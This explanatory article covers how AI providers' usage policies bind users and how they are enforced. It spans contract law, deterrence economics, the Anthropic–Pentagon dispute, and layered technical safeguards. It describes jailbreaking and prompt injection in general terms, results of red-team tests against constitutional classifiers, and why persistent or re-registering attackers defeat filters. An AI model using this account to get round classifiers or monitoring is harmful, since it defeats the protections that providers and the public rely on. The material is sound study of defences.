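# Preventing users from circumventing written usage restrictions on AI systems

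## What are written usage restrictions, and whom do they bind?

A usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's list of what people may not do with its system. It typically prohibits disinformation, harassment, invasions of privacy and the sexual abuse of children. Companies write these policies because their models are general-purpose. A model that can write a bank's letter to its customers can also write a fraudster's imitation of that letter, and the two texts may be nearly identical. Policies therefore define most prohibited uses by their purpose and effect.

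Some people break these rules, so companies back them with safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that block, detect or punish a forbidden use. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and closing an account. A violation is any use that the policy forbids, whether or not a safeguard stood in the way. Circumvention is the narrower act of deliberately getting past a safeguard to do what the policy forbids. Someone who asks for a forbidden thing and gets it at once has violated the policy without circumventing a safeguard.

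Up to three parties are involved when someone uses an AI system. The provider develops the model and offers access to it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. The user types, speaks or uploads something. There may also be a deployer, a business that builds the provider's model into its own product, such as a customer service chatbot or a talking toy. Deployers usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. When a child talks to an AI toy, the toy's software typically sends the words to the provider's model and then speaks the reply. The request reaches the provider under the toy maker's account, and the provider may not know who is speaking.

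A usage policy governs what people do with an AI system. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, distinguishes it from two documents that look similar. A model behaviour policy sets out what the model itself should do, such as which requests it should refuse. A model card describes a model and its intended uses but is not an enforceable contract.

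### How a policy becomes a contract term

A list of forbidden uses becomes binding only when the provider writes it into an agreement. According to Klyman, this agreement is either the terms of service or, often for downloadable models, a copyright licence. Private individuals can enter into one almost without noticing. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are a contract that includes the usage policy, and a person accepts them by accessing the service.

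Businesses have their own agreements. A company that accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms* also accepts the usage policies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. They allow the customer to use the service to power products for its own customers and end users.

Written restrictions bind those end users least securely, because they may have agreed to nothing with the provider. Under the business agreement of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, giving a customer API access creates no direct contract between xAI and the people who use the customer's product, and the customer stays responsible to xAI. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their own users within the policy. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require customers to ensure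 that their end users also use the API only as its documentation allows.

The penalty can then fall on someone other than the person who broke the rules. A clause of Anthropic's commercial terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lets the company suspend a customer's access if "Customer or any User" breaks the policies. One abusive user could in principle cause a deployer to lose its product and other users to lose a service they had used properly. This gives deployers a strong reason to police their users, but gives an abusive user much less reason to comply, since they may be able to switch easily to another product.

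Cloud companies add another intermediary when they sell access to other firms' models. Anthropic (2024) applied its usage policy to customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud, but under those terms it received only usage data, such as volumes, and not the content of requests. By contrast, in its services agreement with direct customers, OpenAI reserves the right to use their content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

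### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, all of whom Anthropic calls "users". The term includes both a toy maker and the child who plays with the toy.

The rules come in three tiers. Universal Usage Standards are prohibitions that apply to everyone. High-risk Use Case Requirements allow certain uses under conditions. For example, a business that has Claude recommend whom to hire or whether to grant a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation, with authority to change it, and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. Additional Use Case Guidelines cover particular kinds of product. Consumer chatbots must disclose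 that they are AI, and products for minors must meet extra requirements.

In a section headed "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", Anthropic forbids users to bypass the restrictions in its products without prior authorisation. It names two methods, jailbreaking (talking a model into producing what it should refuse) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material the model will read). It also forbids ban evasion, which means returning under another account after a ban, and this rule extends to anyone who lends a banned person access. Users also may not spread malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection, or resell Claude through unauthorised channels.

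Anthropic's sanctions range from a warning, through throttled, limited or suspended access, to termination. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the text with the September 2025 version and found that Anthropic may now act if it suspects a violation, whereas before it acted if it learned of one. Anthropic also added the warning and the limit to its list of responses, which makes the lower threshold somewhat less harsh. Other rules loosened, and a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting was removed, for instance. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited this, but in passages scattered over several sections, which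 it gathered into one.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Filters make mistakes, and they also cover subjects on which legitimate and harmful work look alike. A request that passes every filter may still violate the policy. Security and biology professionals can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers.

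OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), published on 21 October 2026 and in effect from 20 November, are shorter and more general than Anthropic's. They list "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" as prohibited uses, alongside weapons development and threats. Anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal. OpenAI, too, makes case-by-case exceptions for particular partners, which may come with written terms.

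The most consequential addition requires any service that lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly to get the company's review and approval first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) names two examples, model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests on to models that other companies run. An ordinary app that uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval. Approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement across services. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives OpenAI's reasoning: some protections are built into the model, but others, such as monitoring, human review and abuse investigations, rely on systems and people around it, and an intermediary can leave these out.

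### From review before launch to monitoring afterwards

OpenAI's early usage policies relied on prior approval. The changelog at the foot of the policies begins in February 2021, when they were "use case guidelines" for developers. OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, and a year later it reorganised the document around App Review, in which developers submitted an application and waited for approval.

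OpenAI gave this up in two steps. On 25 October 2022, it told developers that they no longer had to wait after submitting, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it dropped registration and announced that it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations.

Review before launch and monitoring after it catch different problems. A reviewer can reject a bad plan before it reaches the public, but can't see what users will later type into the finished product. Monitoring covers actual use and can grow with the number of customers in a way that a team of reviewers cannot. But because it begins only once the product is running, some forbidden uses will succeed before anyone notices them, and the written rule is about as effective as the provider's ability to detect violations. The 2026 approval rule brings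 review back for intermediaries, where OpenAI would otherwise depend on someone else's monitoring, but changes nothing for the great majority of apps.

### How much policies differ

No common standard determines what a policy must forbid. Klyman reviewed the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and identified 127 categories of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of them, OpenAI's covered 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi covered 6. The most common prohibitions were on harassment and on misinformation or disinformation, each in 26 policies. Child sexual abuse material and other harm to children appeared in 21. Only nine policies explicitly restricted political content, seven restricted weapons, and four restricted plagiarism.

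These counts measure wording more than strictness. Klyman recorded a category only where a policy used nearly identical language, and all 30 policies also had a general ban on illegal content, which would cover much of what the shorter lists left out. A long list also doesn't show that a company enforces it. Developers who released their models for download had slightly more prohibitions on average than those who did not (24.5 against 20), and one explanation Klyman offers is that a ban places little burden on a developer who cannot enforce it anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since the survey, so it describes an early stage.

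These differences still caused practical problems. Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven developers at the time. Klyman counted two policies as agreeing on a category if both prohibited it or neither mentioned it. By that measure, Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of the 127 categories. A company that distributes all these models must either enforce each developer's policy separately or apply the strictest rule on every point to all of them. Users who move between products also find it hard to know what each one forbids. Klyman argues, too, that developers invest less in training models to refuse the rarer kinds of forbidden request, so unusual prohibitions are likely to have weak safeguards.

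### Four different failures

News reports about AI misuse tend to run together four situations that call for different remedies, though a single incident can combine several.

A user can break a rule without any trick if no safeguard covers it. Suppose a student has ChatGPT write an essay and hands it in as original work. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty, but a request for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether it comes from the student or from a teacher preparing a model answer. The dishonesty happens later, when the student hands in the essay, and OpenAI's filters don't cover that step.

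Circumvention requires an obstacle. For example, a user asks for malicious software, is refused, and then disguises the purpose of the request until the model complies. This user breaks both the rule against malware and the rule against bypassing safeguards, and disguising the request is evidence of intent, which is absent from the student's essay request. Better safeguards can help in this case, but they would do little about the essay.

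In other cases the failure lies with an intermediary business. 虎嗅网 describes resellers, some of which draw on pools of cheap accounts and sell access to OpenAI's models at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. An audit cited in the article could not confirm, in 45.83 per cent of its tests, that the reseller was supplying the model it advertised. One reseller, b.ai, attracted more than two million users with blockchain logins and anonymous payment, which are hard to reconcile with a duty to investigate violations and keep out people banned from other services. Such resellers occupy a deployer's position between provider and user. If they do not monitor or identify their customers, a person can misuse the model through them without defeating any safeguard, because the reseller has omitted the safeguards it should have in place.

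Finally, a product can produce harmful output even when its user has broken no rule. For example, a child might ask a talking toy for a bedtime story and get a sexual or dangerous answer. The toy maker may well have broken a rule, since OpenAI forbids its customers to expose minors to age-inappropriate content and has suspended one toy maker's access. But the fault is in the model's behaviour or its setup, so the remedy is to repair or withdraw the product rather than look for a violator among its users.

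## Why does a written rule not stop someone determined to break it?

A usage policy cannot block a request. It works only if users know the rule and either care about obeying it or expect to be caught and lose something. Determined violators have already decided not to care about obeying, so only the expected loss can deter them.

### Few people read the terms

In 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen published *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, a study of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

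Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested the same thing in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, published in 2018. They asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read at normal speed, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent accepted. The researchers had planted absurd clauses in the terms, including one that made the user's first-born child the payment for access, and 98 per cent of the students missed them.

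Neither study covered AI companies, and people can know a rule, such as a ban on fraud, without having read it. Ignorance matters more for rules that a reasonable person wouldn't guess, such as the limits that only some providers place on political content. It matters least for circumvention, because a user who disguises a request after a refusal has just learned that the provider objects. Shorter and clearer policies could therefore prevent some accidental violations, but they would do little to stop deliberate ones.

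### Gain, detection and penalty

Economists have a simple model of deliberate rule-breaking, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A self-interested user breaks the rule when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Two examples with invented numbers show how much it can vary between users of the same service.

Suppose an anonymous user has a 20-dollar account and can make 200 dollars from a forbidden use, such as writing a batch of fraudulent letters. The provider catches half of all such users and closes their accounts. The expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 dollars, so the violation is profitable. Better detection would barely change this, since even a user who was certain to be caught would lose 20 dollars and keep 200. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fraud would stop being worthwhile only if the user had more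 than 400 dollars at stake. If a banned user can open another account, the penalty is even smaller.

A firm whose business depends on access to the model might lose 1 million dollars if the provider cut it off. If the chance of detection is only 5 per cent, the firm's expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 dollars. This is 5,000 times the anonymous user's expected loss, although the firm is ten times less likely to be caught. A 200-dollar violation would be irrational for the firm even at a 0.1 per cent chance of detection. But a violation worth 60,000 dollars would still pay at 5 per cent, so dependence on the provider doesn't guarantee that a firm will follow the rules.

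Long-running operations are also more likely to be detected than single requests. If each forbidden request carries an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, a user who makes twenty of them has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This helps little when one successful request is enough to cause the harm.

The model leaves out that users act on the chance of detection they imagine, which may be far from the real one. It also treats the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect. However, in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for certainty as a deterrent is much more consistent than the evidence for severity. If the same holds for AI services, a provider gains more from catching people reliably than from threatening harsher penalties.

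Some users don't weigh the consequences of breaking a rule. A teenager who makes a humiliating picture of a classmate in a fit of anger probably isn't thinking about the account. Losing a subscription is irrelevant to a person in crisis who asks a chatbot about ways to die, and closing the account may not make that person any safer. These cases call for a safeguard that works at the moment of the request, whatever the user expects to happen later. A state propaganda office, by contrast, may plan carefully, but it doesn't measure its gains in dollars, and a banned account is a minor operating cost.

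The model also predicts too little compliance, because many people obey rules that nobody enforces. It counts only the user's own gains and losses, not the harm to others. A fraud that earns the user 200 dollars may cost the victims thousands, so a penalty that looks proportionate to the price of an account can be tiny compared with the harm.

### Why suing violators rarely helps

A successful lawsuit could hurt a violator far more than losing an account. But the provider has to know whom to sue, and an anonymous account may be linked only to a disposable email address. If the violator lives abroad, a judgment from an American court may be hard to enforce there. The provider must also show what the violation cost it. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters that cheat pensioners out of their savings, the provider still receives its subscription fee. The pensioners can prove a loss,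 but they ordinarily can't sue for breach of the agreement that contains the usage policy because they aren't parties to it, though they may have other claims against the fraudster.

The fullest legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They doubt that many of these terms would survive in court. They pointed out that companies had suspended accounts, but that no creator of a model had yet sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. One obvious opportunity involved the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose licence contains terms that would rule out making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people had used the model to do that. When a lawsuit did follow, San Francisco's City Attorney, a public official, brought it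 against website operators.

Making written terms legally binding is usually easy. Most American courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them through a conspicuous link, even if they never clicked on it. But in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court rejected Meta's claim that a data company had breached its terms by collecting public pages from Facebook and Instagram, because the company could reach those pages without logging in. And a model that someone has copied to another website may reach its users with no terms attached.

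A valid contract still binds only the people who made it. If a user posts a chatbot's output online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can put it to a forbidden use without breaching them. Henderson and Lemley contrast this with copyright, which its owner can assert against anyone. But AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models produce, and many assign any rights they do have to the user.

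This lack of copyright causes a second difficulty, which American lawyers call preemption. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. If a term in effect forbids copying material that the company doesn't own, a court may refuse to enforce it. The courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. On this approach, almost every contract term survives.
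- In a 2022 case, the Second Circuit threw out a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius alleged that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it didn't own the lyrics.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal court in Northern California went further. He held that X could not use terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to build a private copyright system of its own.

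Terms that forbid customers to build a competing model are the most vulnerable to this argument. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonation or malware, have better prospects because they concern privacy or public safety rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group in the United States that hides its location and uses ChatGPT, without logging in, to run a disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued for breach of contract, the group could reply that it had only copied text that OpenAI does not own. OpenAI could answer that it objects to the group's purpose in using the text. They think such a claim might succeed, but they regard the outcome as uncertain, and even a company that won might struggle to calculate its loss.

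They also doubt that AI companies want courts to decide whether terms of use are enforceable. The companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text from other people's websites, sometimes in possible breach of those sites' terms. A ruling that such terms are strictly enforceable could be used against them, while a ruling that they are not would weaken the companies' own policies. They think other laws offer limited help. For example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting past technical locks on copyrighted works, but a model's trained refusals don't fit that description well, partly because users can get past them by accident.

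Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should prohibit harmful uses by statute and that developers should rely more on technical measures. They have some reservations about this result because it leaves developers with fewer ways to stop misuse. They mainly warn policymakers against assuming that the terms work as written. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires companies that license out an AI system to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. A company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed this ability.

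A later case qualifies the argument a little by showing that a large provider will sometimes go to court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its OpenAI-based image service and produce forbidden content. But Microsoft relied mainly on laws against hacking, racketeering and similar wrongs, and the theft gave it much stronger grounds than a breach of its usage policy would have. It first sued ten unnamed defendants, then two months later named four, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Few providers would go to such trouble over an ordinary violation.

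### What the written rule does achieve

Usage policies are still useful. Most users don't want to write malware or harass anyone, and for them a policy mainly settles doubtful cases. A bank that wants Claude to assess loan applications can look up Anthropic's human-review requirement and will probably comply, because it has lawyers who read contracts and its business would suffer if it lost access. Doubts about whether a clause is enforceable matter less to such a firm, because it would usually prefer to avoid even a lawsuit it might win, and the dispute could frighten its customers.

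A published rule also gives the provider grounds for a ban. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally choose whom to serve. But if a customer has paid for a year's access, cutting it off without a reason might breach the contract. A clause that lists forbidden uses and allows suspension for them removes most of that risk. It also gives the provider's staff a common standard and banned users something specific to appeal against.

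These benefits depend on how the provider applies the rule, which outsiders can seldom check. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and he warns that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses. Governments have mostly left enforcement to the companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it does not require providers to enforce them. China's 2023 rules require providers to act against illegal uses, with measures ranging from warnings to ending the service.

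A written rule can also affect people who never read it, because developers use it as a specification when they build safeguards. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Klyman quotes, describes filtering the training data to remove some material that violated its usage policies and training the model to refuse certain requests. The rule's effect on these people depends on the safeguard rather than the text, and some rules had no safeguard. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their providers' terms restricted professional advice.

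### When the customer disputes the rule: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The deterrence model works only if the provider can punish the user. In early 2026, a customer far more powerful than its provider openly objected to a usage rule and punished the provider for keeping it.

The customer was the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. It already used Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The department now insisted on "any lawful use" and wanted the company to remove its safeguards in both areas.

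The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, described this as a simple, commonsense request. He argued that without it, Anthropic could jeopardise military operations and put soldiers at risk. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," he said in a statement that Common Dreams reproduced.

The two sides disagreed over whether the law should be the only limit. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this too. His objection on weapons was mainly that current models were not reliable enough. He added that, to the company's knowledge, neither exclusion had so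 far held back the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon objected that if a private supplier can veto a lawful use, part of the command over military operations passes to a company that nobody elected.

Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards, even though the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force their removal. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential to it.

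The government carried out the first threat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that cancelled contracts could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

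Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two statutes, and the results so far conflict. The California court ruled for the company in August 2026 and called the government's record "slim". At the time, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the measure, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November,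 with the case still open, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head, and presented it as relying on technical limits over written ones. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) asserts that other AI companies had "relied primarily on usage policies as their primary safeguards" in national security work. OpenAI ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. To enforce these limits, it runs the models only in its own cloud deployment, keeps control of the safeguards around them, and has security-cleared staff working alongside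 the government. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not provide. It can also run and update classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden uses, so it doesn't have to take the customer's word that the limits are being followed.

The written part of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon grants much of what Anthropic had refused. It permits use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties these limits to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen them.

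The news site Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cast doubt on OpenAI's red lines. When pressed, OpenAI's representatives could not point to a clause prohibiting bulk collection and analysis of data, and the article suggested that control over the safeguards might be the company's strongest argument. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording ruling out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

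OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke these terms. Ordinary users face the same sanction, but Anthropic's experience suggests that using it against the Pentagon could be expensive. Technical control is more useful because it can stop a forbidden use without a confrontation, provided that the safeguard can recognise it. A classifier can inspect what passes through OpenAI's cloud, but it may not be able to tell whether a search through location records amounts to domestic surveillance. That may depend on whose records they are and why an analyst wants them, and the request may not include either fact.

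## How far can the model and its filters block forbidden uses?

Providers usually put several safeguards between a request and its answer, because each one misses some forbidden requests. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a provider's model, and a visitor asks the assistant to write a program that would lock another firm's files for ransom.

Two defences are in place before the visitor types anything, and one is refusal training. The provider trains the model on many forbidden requests paired with suitable refusals, or has people or other models score its answers and adjusts it towards those that score well. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, such measures cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82 per cent, but users jailbroke it within 24 hours of its release. Refusal is a learned tendency, and the model still knows how to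 write the program, so unusual wording can bring out that knowledge without the refusal.

The other is the system prompt, a set of instructions (such as "discuss only travel") that the travel company places before every conversation, usually out of the visitor's sight. The company can change it in a minute, but the model receives both the system prompt and the visitor's message as text, and may follow the visitor's message when the two conflict.

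When the request arrives, an input classifier scores it for signs of forbidden content. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the system can stop the reply partway through. A late stop may help little, because the visitor has already read part of the reply.

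When a request is finally blocked, the user may see a refusal or a reply that breaks off. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, also has a softer block. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to a weaker Claude model. This still gives innocent users an answer while limiting attackers to a less capable assistant.

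### From a written rule to a trained filter

A usage policy is too general to train a classifier on. "Do not develop weapons" doesn't settle whether a chemistry student may ask how a household cleaner works. Anthropic therefore writes a narrower rulebook for each field, which it calls a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons in Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, allows explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turned these rules into a classifier in five steps:

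1. A model without refusal training wrote requests for every permitted and forbidden category, and then answers to them.
2. A second model discarded any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software translated and rephrased the examples and added known kinds of disguise, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content whatever the wording.
4. A model invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
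5. The researchers added a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trained a smaller language model to separate the forbidden examples from the rest.

The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry. The researchers trained the output filter's classifier to predict at every token whether the complete reply would be harmful.

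A trained classifier is fast, but changing a rule requires making new examples and retraining. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in the summer of 2026, it took several weeks to rewrite the constitution, consult experts, retrain and check.

A newer method is to give the written policy to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, and have it check each case against the policy. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reasoning models among the company's tools for detecting violations. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that take any written policy as input and output their reasoning with each decision. An operator can change a rule by editing the policy text. But reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on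 tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate. Providers can combine the two by screening every message with a classifier that needs little computing power and sending only doubtful cases to the reasoning model.

### What the best measured defences achieve

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to 15,000 dollars. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost every forbidden question in a field. Testing for this makes sense when the concern is weapons, because a novice would need many correct answers in a row and couldn't tell which were wrong. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no tester got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although some did extract harmful information. That version refused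 far too many ordinary requests to be usable.

The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it, using attacks that were not in its training data. The model refused 14 per cent of the attacks without classifiers and over 95 per cent with them. The classifiers also made the system refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of real traffic and use 23.7 per cent more computing.

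*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that corrects a weakness in that design. The old output filter checked the reply without the request, so it could pass a reply that was harmful only in context. The new "exchange classifier" scores the two together. This made the system safer but required 50% more computation.

The researchers brought the cost down with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. By their estimate for one mid-sized model, a probe needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe watches everything and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier. For those cases the system combines the two scores:

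final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table shows results for the four designs Cunningham and colleagues compared. A "serious hole" is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Added computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious holes found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
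|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design requires much less extra computation. If the old design added the 23.7 per cent reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1 per cent. The other gains are less certain. The researchers compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent. These rates also include correct refusals, so they are not pure false positive rates.

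The evidence on safety is encouraging but thin, since it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a roughly 12 per cent chance of one or none. In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

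These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder to block because so much legitimate programming resembles it. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply a working exploit. In June 2026, the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

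Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the reported method "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic already knew about that method, and the rate for the next one could be quite different. The company said that anything still getting through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that the reported method had not exposed any capability unique to its strongest models. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also admitted that the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

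In its September 2026 system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Its misuse report from the same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one relied on models other than Fable and Mythos. The stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones.

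A provider can also accept weaker evidence when it is only choosing which conversations to examine further. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after replying. On Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

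That rate would be far too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Among a million conversations, the method would correctly flag about 780 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only 7 per cent of the flags would be right. The method is better suited to choosing cases for further checks, including human review. The 78 per cent figure also measures agreement with another classifier, which itself makes mistakes.

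### Why persistence favours the attacker

A filter has to work every time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. After 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and after 300 it is 95 per cent.

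Real attempts aren't independent. Resending a blocked message will often get it blocked again, which helps the defender. But an attacker who varies the message learns something from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. An attacker who finds a reliable method can also share it with others.

The attacker's cumulative risk of detection also rises with each attempt. If every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of a permanent ban, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. A filter is therefore much more effective when the provider also removes people who keep testing it. If they can return under new accounts, their chance of eventually succeeding rises back towards 100 per cent.

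Adding layers helps only if they fail on different requests. Three filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, if their errors were unrelated. If all three miss the same attacks, they let through 10 per cent. In real systems the errors partly overlap, often because developers train their filters on similar examples.

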